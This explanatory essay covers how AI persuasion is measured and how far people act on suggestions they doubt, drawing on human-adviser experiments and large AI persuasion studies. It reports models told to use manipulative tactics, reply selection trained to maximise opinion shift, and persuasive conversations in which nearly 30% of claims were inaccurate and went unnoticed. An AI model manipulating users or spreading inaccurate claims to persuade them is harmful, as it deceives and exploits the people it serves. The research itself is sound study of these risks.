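# Evaluating AI persuasiveness and whether users accept suggestions they doubt

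## Believing, trusting and accepting

Researchers on AI persuasion study how the output of AI systems, especially chatbots, changes what people think and do. They usually ask people how much they agree with a statement, have them read an AI's text or talk with a chatbot, and then ask again. This procedure can miss cases where people act on a suggestion they doubt. Suppose a man who sleeps badly asks a chatbot about a herbal supplement, and the chatbot recommends it. He replies that he doubts it works, but orders a bottle anyway. A researcher who asked only for his opinion before and after would find no change, even though he followed the recommendation.

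We need five terms to describe him, and the literature does not use them uniformly. Persuasion is a change in a person's belief or behaviour caused by a message or conversation. The chat persuaded the man if he bought the bottle because of it, even though his belief stayed the same. It did not persuade him if he would have bought the bottle anyway. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, also uses the word for changes in either belief or behaviour. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), however, persuasion means a shift in attitude, and effects on decisions are called reliance. Anyone comparing "persuasion" figures from two papers should check which sense each one uses.

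The man's stated belief is what he says he thinks of the claim. In this case, he says the supplement probably does nothing for sleep. Researchers record stated belief on an agreement scale or as a probability ("one chance in five that it helps"). Trust is a judgement of the source, in this case how reliable or well-meaning he thinks the chatbot is, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Acceptance is doing or choosing what a suggestion recommends, whatever one says about it, so ordering the bottle counts. Reliance is how far a person's decisions follow an adviser's recommendations, and it is easiest to see over many decisions. A man who buys, eats and invests as the chatbot advises relies on it heavily, whether or not he speaks well of it.

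*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 papers, classes trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and notes that someone may have to rely on a system they don't trust highly. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gives it. Chat transcripts can't settle whether a user believed or followed a suggestion, because they record what users write next but largely miss their private beliefs and later decisions (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026). For example, a transcript may end with a user doubting a product recommendation, while the order he then places is recorded in a shop's database.

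### Three kinds of doubt

"He doubts it" can mean several things, and writers sometimes cite evidence about one of them as though it bore on another.

He may doubt the claim. The supplement, he thinks, probably doesn't help anyone sleep, even if the chatbot is generally right about such things.

A user may doubt the chatbot because it got his last two medical questions wrong, or because it belongs to the company that sells the supplement it recommends. He therefore discounts its advice, but he finds this particular claim plausible because his sister is convinced the supplement works.

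Or he may know that the material is fabricated, because he has looked up the clinical trial that the chatbot quoted and found that it doesn't exist. This still leaves open whether the supplement works, since a made-up trial isn't evidence that it doesn't.

The last case depends on what the person knows. Akbulut and colleagues ran an experiment on food supplements they had invented, including the ingredients and side effects, and told participants this only at the end. Participants didn't know the material was fabricated when they responded, so their choices cannot show how people treat material they know to be fake.

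An experiment with a quiz shows how far apart the source and the claim can lie. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave 123 psychology students two-option questions on physics, probability and similar subjects. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, answered again, and saw the right answer after every round. For one group the adviser argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four rounds. In the fifth, 61% of that group still ended up choosing the adviser's answer, where chance would have produced about 40%. Yet in the closing survey the group put their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 on a seven-point scale. (Some of this distrust may be younger than the choice, because the students learned the answer to the fifth question before they filled in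 the survey.)

The confidence ratings suggest that the students believed the answers they chose. On the fifth question, their average confidence in their answer rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it. That average covers all the groups, including those with a better adviser. In the badly advised group, the shift towards the adviser's answer was smaller and only marginally statistically significant. Still, many students seem to have thought poorly of the adviser but believed its answer to this question.

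### Belief and acceptance in one table

Belief in the claim and acceptance of the suggestion can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations.

| | Accepts the suggestion | Does not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| **Believes the claim** | Persuaded and acting | Persuaded but not acting |
| **Doubts the claim** | Acting while doubting | Unmoved |

Someone who is persuaded and acts thinks the supplement works and orders it. Someone who is persuaded but doesn't act thinks it works but doesn't order it, perhaps because the price puts him off or he never gets round to it. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) warn of this kind of gap, in which users may report being influenced without acting on it. The man with the bottle acts despite his doubts. Someone who is unmoved neither believes the supplement works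 nor buys it.

Belief comes in degrees, so a researcher has to choose a cutoff, such as an even chance that the claim is true. With that cutoff, a man whose confidence rises from 5% to 40% stays in the bottom row, even though he has changed his mind a good deal. The label "persuaded" also assumes that the conversation caused the belief, which a researcher cannot establish from someone's final state alone. The rows could instead record trust in the source, which would move the man with the unreliable chatbot and the enthusiastic sister to a different row. A study therefore has to specify whether its table records doubt about the claim or doubt about the source.

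As an invented example, suppose two chatbots each recommend the supplement to 100 people, none of whom believed in it or meant to buy it. After talking to either chatbot, 30 people believe that it works, and 20 of those 30 order a bottle. Among the 70 who still doubt it, 2 of the first chatbot's users order a bottle, and 38 of the second's do. In total, the first chatbot's users order 22 bottles and the second's order 58. A score based on opinion gives both chatbots 30 out of 100, because it counts only how many people believe the supplement works, regardless of how many believers or doubters order it.

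Counting only orders has a similar fault, because it combines buyers who need different help. Of the second chatbot's 58 buyers, 20 believe the claim and 38 do not. A correction stating that the supplement does not work might stop some of the believers, but it would tell the doubters nothing new.

Recording both a belief and an action is still not enough if the design ties one to the other. In the supplement experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, participants compared two products, marked which they preferred on a scale from 0 to 100, and could then give up part of their bonus to try the one they had chosen. This is close to the opening case, and accepting cost participants real money. But participants who thought both products worthless still had to mark a point on the scale, and the product they were offered always matched their stated preference. The researchers therefore couldn't tell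 whether anyone had paid for a product they thought useless.

### Why a quiz answer is a report of belief

Quizzes have a related problem. When the task is to pick the correct answer, picking B is a way of reporting that B is probably correct, so choice and belief are nearly the same measurement. A person who switches to the chatbot's answer therefore appears to have changed their mind. Researchers can detect acceptance despite disbelief only if they record the person's choice and, separately, the probability the person gives to each option.

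Jones and colleagues partly separate belief from acceptance by having students choose an answer and then rate their confidence in it from 0% to 100%. In their scoring, however, 0% means entirely unsure, and every rating above it counts in favour of the chosen answer. Suppose a student gave in to the adviser and picked B while thinking B had a 30% chance of being right. If he entered 30, the analysis would treat him as mildly confident in B. It would be clearer to ask students for the chance that each answer is right, and then ask separately which one they want to hand in. A supplement order makes this separation easier, because people can buy a product without declaring that it works.

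### The vocabulary of the experiments

To learn whether a chatbot moved anyone from one cell to another, researchers need a comparison with people who did not get its advice. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India to different groups. In each subject area, about a third talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, a third to a model that had a goal to push but no such instructions, and a third to no AI. Because chance decided who joined each group and the groups were large, they should contain similar proportions of credulous and cautious people. Any difference afterwards then comes from either the treatment or luck, and statistical tests estimate how much luck could explain.

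The meaning of a result depends on what the control group gets. Control participants in that study turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to reading one-sided arguments. In the supplement experiment, the model without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. The cards, which posed as focus-group reviews, were unusually effective in that experiment, so this result doesn't mean that talking to the model put people off.

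Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used a different control. Some of their UK participants talked to an AI that urged them to sign a real petition, while the control group talked to an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, so the comparison measures the whole effect of being urged. Urging raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. If 20% of a control group signed, for example, an increase of 12.8 percentage points would bring the share to 32.8%, a relative increase of 64%.

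The same experiments produced results similar to those of the invented chatbots above. Across 15 versions of the conversation in the first study, the effect on support for the petition had practically no correlation with the effect on signing it (0.05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). Across eight versions in the second study, the correlation was 0.18. With so few versions, the studies could have missed a moderate link, but ranking the conversations by their effect on opinion would have been a poor guide to which ones led to signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues found the effect on action concentrated among people who already supported the petition. A supporter who goes on to sign moves along the top row of the table, so this is not evidence of people acting while doubting.

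A choice is incentive-compatible when participants do best by answering or choosing as they really think. Carrillo and colleagues asked people to divide a hypothetical 100 euros between themselves and a charity, so generosity cost them nothing. Participants in one study of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gave real money, although Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the sums were fractions of a pound. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance experiment, UK participants could keep a £1 bonus or stake it on the investment strategy they had just settled on, believing that a replay of past markets might double the stake, preserve it or halve it. Staking the pound was meant to show faith in the strategy, but even a decision about real money can be a loose measure of belief. Doubling adds £1 and halving takes away 50p,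 so someone who thought the two equally likely would still do best, on average, to stake the pound.

A demand effect is a change in participants' answers or behaviour to fit what they think the researchers want. A participant who has just spent seven minutes with a chatbot urging him to sign a petition can guess the study's purpose and go along with it. Measuring actions that require some sacrifice offers some protection. Moving a slider requires none, entering a name and email address on a campaign's website requires a little, and giving up bonus money requires more. Demand effects are a worse problem in studies of acceptance despite doubt. A participant who orders the supplement to please the researcher, then honestly reports that he thinks it useless, is counted as acting despite doubt, even though the chatbot may not have influenced him.

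### Why developers and public bodies test for persuasion

Developers and governments run such tests because they think large-scale manipulation by AI could cause serious harm. Akbulut and colleagues use "manipulation" to mean persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Google added manipulation in September 2025 to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists the dangerous abilities the company watches for. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" where the stakes are high. Google DeepMind (2026) still calls the threshold for this ability exploratory.

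Public bodies have their own reasons to measure it. The UK's AI Security Institute took part in the petition experiments. The EU's code of practice on AI, a voluntary companion to its AI Act, requires model providers to always assess four risks. One of them is harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, also includes techniques that people are aware of but still cannot control or resist. This is close to the case of the man with the bottle, but being aware of a technique is different from disbelieving a claim. He might notice that the chatbot was flattering him and still think the supplement worked.

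## Why people act on suggestions they doubt

The man who ordered a supplement he doubted may have felt awkward about turning down a chatbot that had been patient with him. The recommendation may have felt right even though he could see that the evidence was thin. He may have decided that a cheap bottle was worth a small chance of sleeping better. Or he may have been tired and found it easier to let the chatbot decide than to look into it. Psychologists and decision theorists have studied all these reasons, mostly with human advisers or with no adviser at all. The reason matters because it affects what would have stopped him. For example, a higher price would put off a man who is making a bet, while privacy would do more to help a man who is embarrassed to refuse.

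### Going along in public

Social psychologists distinguish public compliance (doing what others want while they can see it) from private acceptance (coming to agree with them). Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s are the best-known demonstration. A participant had to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after hearing several people who were secretly working for Asch give the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, yet participants gave the group's answer about a third of the time. Some admitted afterwards that they had known it was wrong. When Asch let participants write their answers down, they went along with the group much less.

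Leon Festinger argued in 1953 that people comply without agreeing when they face a penalty for refusing and can't easily leave. Herbert Kelman argued in 1958 that people who merely comply act on an idea only while someone with power over them can see, whereas people who have accepted it also act on it unobserved. Kelman also described identification, in which people adopt a view because they value their relationship with its source.

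If social pressure explains why people follow advice they doubt, fewer of them should follow it when they can decide alone.

### Six experiments with a biased adviser

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, tested this with advisers who stood to gain from giving bad advice. For the first experiment, they recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a stranger, the chooser. The chooser picked lottery A or B and then rolled a die for a prize. The gift vouchers among A's six prizes were worth a total of $30, and those among B's were worth $15, so picking B cost a chooser about $2.50 on average. In a pilot, 98% of people preferred A. Choosers saw the full list of prizes before deciding, so advisers knew nothing about the lotteries that choosers didn't.

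Some advisers got a roll of the die whichever option the chooser picked. Of these, 93% recommended A, and 93% of their choosers took it. The other advisers got a roll only if the chooser picked B, and most of them recommended B. Some of these advisers had to write on the advice form that they would gain from B and get nothing from A, while the rest had instructions not to mention it. The chooser then decided while the adviser watched.

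When the adviser recommended B without disclosing a conflict of interest, 53% of choosers took B. When the adviser disclosed the conflict, 81% did, even though they trusted the adviser less. Choosers rated how far the adviser had put their interests first at 3.35 out of 5 without disclosure and 2.86 with it. With disclosure, they also reported a stronger wish to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect. A chooser who learns that the adviser gains from B takes the recommendation as a request, which is hard to refuse in person.

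The other five experiments varied the prizes, how choosers learned of the conflict, and how private the choice was. The table shows the share of choosers who took the worse lottery after their adviser recommended it.

| Experiment | Adviser kept quiet | Researchers' note revealed the conflict | Adviser revealed the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | – | 81% |
| 2: larger prizes | 36% | – | 82% |
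| 3 | – | 52% | 84% |
| 4 | – | 47% if the adviser didn't know of the note, 72% if he did | 92% |
| 5: choosing alone | 15% | – | 59% |
| 5: choosing in front of the adviser | 28% | – | 88% |
| 5: the same people reconsidering alone | 28% | – | 50% |
| 6: adviser knew of a prize the chooser didn't | 64% | – | 87% |

In the second experiment, picking B cost about $5 on average, twice as much as before. Choosers who didn't know of the conflict took B less often than in the first experiment, as one would expect. Those who did know took it just as often. (The two groups differed in other ways, since most of the second lot were students.)

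In the third and fourth experiments, choosers trusted the adviser about equally little whether they learned of the conflict from him or from a note. But far fewer took the bad lottery after reading a note, and the fewest did so when they knew the adviser was unaware of the note. In that case, he could not take a refusal as unwillingness to do him a favour. A trust questionnaire would have shown almost no difference between groups in which 47% and 92% of people followed the adviser's recommendation.

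Privacy reduced the effect without removing it. Among people who chose after the adviser had left, disclosure still raised the share taking B from 15% to 59%. (The figures were 12% and 42% when counting every chooser, whatever the adviser recommended.) The choice wasn't fully anonymous, because the adviser would find out days later, when a $5 voucher did or didn't arrive. Some choosers may also have given up a couple of dollars out of generosity, so that a stranger could have five. Sah and colleagues doubt this, and point out that informed choosers in the first experiment were less pleased with their choice and liked their adviser slightly less. But the later experiments found no such differences, so generosity remains a possible explanation for the private choices.

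Other choosers decided in front of the adviser and could change their minds after he left. Of those who had heard the disclosure and taken B, 43% switched to A. No one switched among the choosers whose adviser had disclosed nothing, so the invitation to reconsider was probably not enough alone to change people's minds. After the switching, 50% of choosers who had heard the disclosure still took B, against 28% of those who had not. This gap was no longer statistically significant, but with only 49 pairs the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

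These reversals are also the best evidence that people were acting against their own judgement. Choosers rated A as more attractive on average, but that average includes everyone who took A, and some of those who took B may have liked its prizes. Liking B's prizes doesn't as easily explain why someone would pick B in company but A when alone. The ratings of pressure are weaker evidence because choosers gave them after choosing and may have used them to explain a choice they regretted.

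### The fear of seeming to accuse

In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) describe what they call insinuation anxiety, another pressure alongside the wish to help. A patient who declines to join a drug trial might just be happy with his current drug. But if the doctor has mentioned a fee for enrolling patients, declining can look like an accusation that the fee has corrupted the doctor. The patient may say yes to avoid giving that impression.

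*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reviews later experiments in which the three researchers tested this. In one, a smartly dressed man paid more than 250 ferry passengers $5 each to fill in a short survey, then offered to swap the money for a lottery ticket worth between nothing and $10, and on average slightly less than $5. With no recommendation, 8% took the ticket. When he suggested it, 20% did. When he added that he would get a small bonus if they took it, 42% did, although they trusted him less. The disclosure raised the share of women who took the ticket from 15% to 47%, but made no clear difference among men. Taking the ticket cost passengers only 28 cents on average, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly the pressure would affect them if more money were at stake.

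The team also played people a recording of a doctor and asked them to imagine being his patient. When the doctor disclosed a fee, trust fell and insinuation anxiety rose, as on the ferry. But participants were no more willing to follow his advice, and in some versions were less willing. People imagining a conversation may underestimate how awkward refusing would be. If so, studies that ask people what they would do will tend to miss those who would follow advice they distrust to avoid that awkwardness.

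Disclosing a bias can also make people trust an adviser more. Sah describes an experiment in which about 450 men watched an actor playing a surgeon explain two treatments for prostate cancer. When he admitted that as a surgeon he was biased towards surgery, 74% chose it, compared with 65% when he didn't. The men also rated his expertise more highly when he disclosed the bias. Men who chose surgery because they trusted him more weren't acting despite doubt. Researchers therefore can't assume that a warning made people doubt the advice and need to ask them whether it did.

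### Following a hunch one knows is wrong

People can act against their better judgement even when nobody is watching. The New York Times' *Believing What You Don't Believe* gives the example of baseball fans in Kansas City who wear a lucky hat in front of the television. Most of them would agree that the hat can't affect a game 1,200 miles away, but they won't watch without it. In *Believing What We Do Not Believe*, Risen (2016) uses the term "acquiescence" for recognising that an intuition is wrong and following it anyway. Many psychologists explain judgement by two processes, a quick intuitive one and a slower one that checks its results, and they often assume that anyone who spots an error will correct it. To account for acquiescence, they have to treat spotting an error and correcting it as separate steps.

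A fan who gives a lucky hat a one-in-a-million chance of helping loses nothing by wearing it, so wearing it doesn't prove that people act against their beliefs. Kuhn's *The Powerful Role of Magical Beliefs in Our Everyday Thinking* describes research by the psychologist Eugene Subbotsky suggesting that adults who deny believing in magic may drop the denial once it could have bad consequences for them, so they may have been less sure than they claimed.

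To rule this out, Walco and Risen (2016), in *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition*, used games in which the odds are known and the intuitive choice is worse. In one game, participants learned that one of three envelopes held $5, wrote their name on the envelope they guessed, and could then exchange it for the other two. Exchanging doubles the chance of winning from one in three to two in three, so refusing costs $1.67 on average. A control group chose between one envelope and two without guessing first. Of the 150 participants, 118 recognised that two envelopes were more likely to win. Even among these 118, people who had written their name on an envelope were more likely than the control group to settle for one.

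In a blackjack study, many players also drew another card with 13 against a dealer's 4, even though they knew they should stop. A study with marbles gave a less clear result. Participants could draw from a tray with 10 winning marbles in 100 or from one with a single winner in 9, which offered slightly better odds. The larger number of winners made the first tray feel luckier, but people who knew the odds didn't choose it significantly more often than a control tray with one winner in 10.

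The Association for Psychological Science's *Intuition May Overpower Probability in Decision Making* describes another study, on American football. Participants decided whether a team should kick the ball away, as many people's intuition suggests, or keep it and try to gain the last few yards, which the statistics favoured. Of the 205 people who saw this version of the problem, 81 felt that kicking was right but recognised that keeping the ball was the better choice. Over half of those 81, about a fifth of the group, chose to kick anyway. Across all the studies, between 30% and just over 50% of people with a faulty intuition followed it.

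These choices are hard to explain as embarrassment or a long-shot bet, because the participants had no adviser to please and had themselves identified the option more likely to win. However, they may not have thought they were making a mistake. Walco suggests that people may accept what is true in general and then find a reason why the case in front of them is different. For example, a participant might tell himself that this team would fumble the ball.

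Applying these studies to advice also takes an extra step, because participants followed their own intuitions and an AI's suggestion comes from outside. The suggestion could work the same way if it felt strongly right to the user, perhaps because the chatbot vividly described how a herb calms the nerves. The user would then go on privately accepting it, even after reading that the herb had failed in trials. A bland version of the same recommendation should have less influence.

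### When a doubtful bet is a good one

Some people who act on a suggestion they disbelieve are choosing sensibly. Suppose that following a suggestion brings a net gain G if it is right and a loss L if it is wrong, compared with ignoring it. If p is the probability that it is right, following it brings pG in expected gains and (1 − p)L in expected losses. It pays on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to:

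p > L / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Suppose the supplement costs £1 and sleeping better would be worth £10 to the man. If it works, he is £9 better off, so G is 9. If it doesn't, he loses the £1 he paid, so L is 1. The break-even probability is therefore 1/10, or 10%. If he gives the supplement a 20% chance of working, he thinks the claim is probably false, but buying the bottle still gains him £1 on average (0.2 × £9 − 0.8 × £1). If he gave it only a 5% chance, buying would lose him 50p on average.

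A buyer who reasons like this should respond to the price, but not to whether anyone is watching. At £5 a bottle, G and L are both 5, so the break-even probability is 50% and the man who gives the supplement a 20% chance should not buy it. The calculation also shows why 50% is a poor cutoff for judging people's choices. When the break-even probability is 10%, someone who gives the supplement a 20% chance counts as a doubter under that cutoff, but only a purchase by someone who gives it less than 10% needs another explanation. In the finance experiment described earlier, where participants could double a £1 bonus or lose half of it, the same formula gives a break-even probability of one third.

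The man's numbers may be wrong. If the supplement left him groggy every morning and he would pay £5 to avoid that, G would fall to 4, L would rise to 6, and the break-even probability would be 60%. A chatbot that didn't mention the side effect could lead him to make a bad purchase that looked good on his own figures.

The chatbot could also change what he does without changing his belief. In this example, the break-even probability is the price divided by the value of a cure, £1 over £10, or 10%. Suppose the chatbot dwells on how much better his life would be with proper sleep, until he values a cure at £50. The break-even probability drops to 2%, and a man who gives the supplement a 5% chance of working now has reason to buy it.

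The same formula can include social pressure. If he would pay an amount S to avoid the awkwardness of refusing, he will buy when p is greater than (L − S) / (G + L). With S at 50p, the threshold falls from 10% to 5%, and if S is more than the £1 price, he buys however unlikely the supplement is to work. Ordinary hedging can't explain the choices in the first five lottery experiments by Sah and colleagues, because the choosers could see every prize and had no hidden quality to bet on. In the sixth, each lottery included a mystery gift that only the adviser had seen, so a chooser could reasonably wonder whether he was right about B.

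### Saving effort and deferring

Checking whether a suggestion is right takes time and may not be worth the trouble. *Rationally irrational*, a paper on why people leave reasoning errors uncorrected, argues that someone who has detected an error weighs up whether it is worth correcting. For example, if the man who gives the supplement a 20% chance of working could find out for certain, he would save £1 in the four cases out of five where it doesn't work, so the answer is worth 80p to him. If he would rather pay 80p than spend an evening reading medical trials, it makes sense to order the bottle without checking.

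Many people probably accept a suggestion without estimating how likely it is to be right. *Belief* describes a philosophical account on which people automatically believe what they take in and need effort to reject it. The evidence includes a 1993 experiment in which distracted participants let details labelled as false affect the prison sentences they recommended. If people accept suggestions because it takes less effort, they should follow doubtful advice more often when they are tired or busy, and less often when checking is quick. Higher stakes should matter mainly if they make people stop and think.

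People also defer to an adviser who seems to know more than they do, even when they have reason to distrust him, because they can't tell how far to discount what he says. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from better-informed advisers. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount their advice enough to make up for it, so the guessers ended up with less money than they would have had without the disclosure.

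The guessers doubted the source, since they knew their adviser was biased, but they still let the advice shape what they believed. They were paid for accuracy, so their final guesses presumably reflected those beliefs. The students in the quiz experiment described earlier seem to have done much the same with an AI adviser they rated poorly. In another study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people took a single piece of biased advice almost at face value but gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone with no conflict of interest. The second opinion gave them something to compare the biased advice with, which a warning alone doesn't provide.

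### When the adviser is a machine

A chatbot has no bonus to lose if a user refuses its advice, and most users presumably don't think that doubting it will hurt its feelings. Both the panhandler effect and insinuation anxiety should therefore weaken, and may vanish, when a machine gives the advice. Sah and colleagues used only human advisers, so their experiments can't confirm this. In the closest conditions they tested, people chose alone, or the adviser didn't know what they had been told. Acceptance fell in both cases, but a person still stood to gain from the choice.

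Some social pressure could remain when the suggestion comes from a machine. A user who talks to a chatbot every evening may value the relationship enough to adopt its views, which would be a case of Kelman's identification. The pressure may also come from other people. A patient may not want to reject a program's recommendation while the doctor who uses it is in the room, and a participant in an experiment knows that researchers will read what he typed.

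The other explanations depend less on who gives the advice. People followed bad hunches about envelopes and playing cards with no adviser present. A cheap supplement with a 20% chance of working is an equally good bet whether a chatbot or a neighbour recommends it. Low effort might even matter more with a chatbot, since asking it takes seconds and checking its answer can take an hour.

The experiments with AI advisers described so far don't separate these explanations. In the quiz, the students' confidence in their answers rose after the conversation, which suggests deference to the adviser more than politeness. The extra signatures in the petition experiments came mostly from existing supporters, who had little to doubt.

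Disclosing a conflict of interest offers a sharper test. When a human adviser admitted that he would gain from the worse lottery, the share of people taking it rose from 53% to 81%. If people took it more often because they didn't want to disappoint or offend him, a shopping chatbot's admission that its maker earns a commission should instead put buyers off. If more people bought the product after the admission but trusted the chatbot less, they would seem to be treating it much as the choosers in Pittsburgh treated a stranger standing in front of them.

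## Experiments that score persuasion by stated opinion

Most experiments on AI persuasion compare people's stated opinions before and after an AI argues for one side. This comparison can't identify buyers who trust a shopping chatbot less but buy more, because a researcher would have to record both their trust and their purchases.

### From two ratings to one number

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, used this design in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants passed a short writing test and read a consent form, which mentioned that they might talk to an AI. A computer randomly assigned each participant a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with three statements about the issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box.

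Participants were also randomly assigned to talk to a model instructed to persuade them of one side, read a message written by a model, or join a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave the conversation after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same statements again.

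The persuasive effect is the average final rating of the people who talked to the AI minus that of the control group. Suppose the issue is whether cities should charge drivers to enter the centre, and both groups start with an average rating of 30. The group that talked to the AI finishes at 40. The control group finishes at 32, perhaps because answering the question once made people think about it. The effect is 8 points, even though the first group moved by 10.

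An average doesn't show whose opinion changed. Suppose the first group has ten people who all start at 30, and a score above 50 counts as believing the charge. If everyone moves to 40, the average is 40 and all ten still doubt the charge. If eight stay at 30 and two jump to 80, the average is also 40, but two people now believe it. That difference would matter to a campaigner and to anyone studying doubt.

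Researchers can address this by also counting how many people change sides. That count relies on a cutoff, though, so it includes a move from 49 to 51 but not a much larger one from 5 to 45.

### Facts, and what they cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 issues between December 2024 and May 2025. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinion 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

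Larger models were more persuasive, but how developers trained them mattered more. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasion. Two releases of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the training that follows the first, general stage.

The researchers also trained for persuasion directly, using a second model that learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would shift opinion. At each turn, this model picked the most promising of at least a dozen candidate replies. This added 2.3 points on average for the freely available models they tested. It raised a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. Tailoring the argument to the listener, which many people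 had feared, added less than half a point.

The AI was also told to use one of eight approaches, again chosen at random. Focusing on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing each did worse than this plain instruction.

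Hackenburg and colleagues counted 466,769 checkable factual claims. Approaches that used more of them shifted opinion more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Participants didn't choose which approach they got, so differences between participants can't explain this pattern. But a prompt that asks for evidence may also change other things about a conversation, such as how expert the model sounds.

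The models were less accurate when they packed in more claims. A search-enabled model rated 81% of all claims as accurate, and in a sample its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also selected the 500 conversations whose features were expected to make them the most persuasive. These shifted opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Almost 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate.

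The false claims may not have caused the persuasion. Across all conditions, a higher number of inaccurate claims was not associated with a larger effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They also told one large model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

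These figures do not show that people accept claims they know to be false. The fact-checking came after the conversations, and participants had no source for the AI's claims except the AI itself. Some may have doubted what it told them, but the ratings measure only how far they agreed with the policy at the end.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used the same before-and-after ratings to compare AI with skilled human persuaders. The four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policies with either a person or one of several recent models, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

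To find strong human competitors for the AI, the researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited the best to compete. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the policies, and paid them for about eight hours of research each. A third group consisted of 19 professional canvassers, hired at £140 an hour. The top performers in each group could win up to £1,000. The table shows each group's effect on opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved people.

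| Persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same experiment. The other rows compare each group with the AI's average across three experiments.)

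The coaching took two four-hour sessions. Debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterward, they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their one-point improvement could have been due to chance.

In the first experiment, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, though they found it more human. Because the researchers cut length and speed together, the result doesn't show how much either matters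 alone.

The AI also persuaded a larger share of people to change sides than the human persuaders did. Of those who opposed a policy beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. The AI's advantage in the averages therefore did not come only from small shifts in many people's opinions.

Participants were poor at noticing their partner's false claims. The share of claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up. False claims contributed as much as true ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. A researcher who relied on participants' suspicions to find conversations with fabricated material would do little better than chance. In the terms used earlier, doubting the source had almost nothing to do with knowing that its material was false.

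### A pound for charity

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to a persuading AI, to one of 18 human canvassers, or to an AI that did not try to persuade them. Each participant could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The persuading AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

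Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised average giving by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave also gave more. Participants rated the AI higher on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them, including whether it had stirred their emotions and helped them plan to give. This may just be because people who felt convinced gave high marks for everything.

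A donation is better evidence than a slider rating because it involves money, but it doesn't show what the donor believed. Two participants could both have given 50p, even if one was sure it would pay for a vaccine and the other suspected the AI had invented that figure. The researchers scored the donation, so they counted both participants the same.

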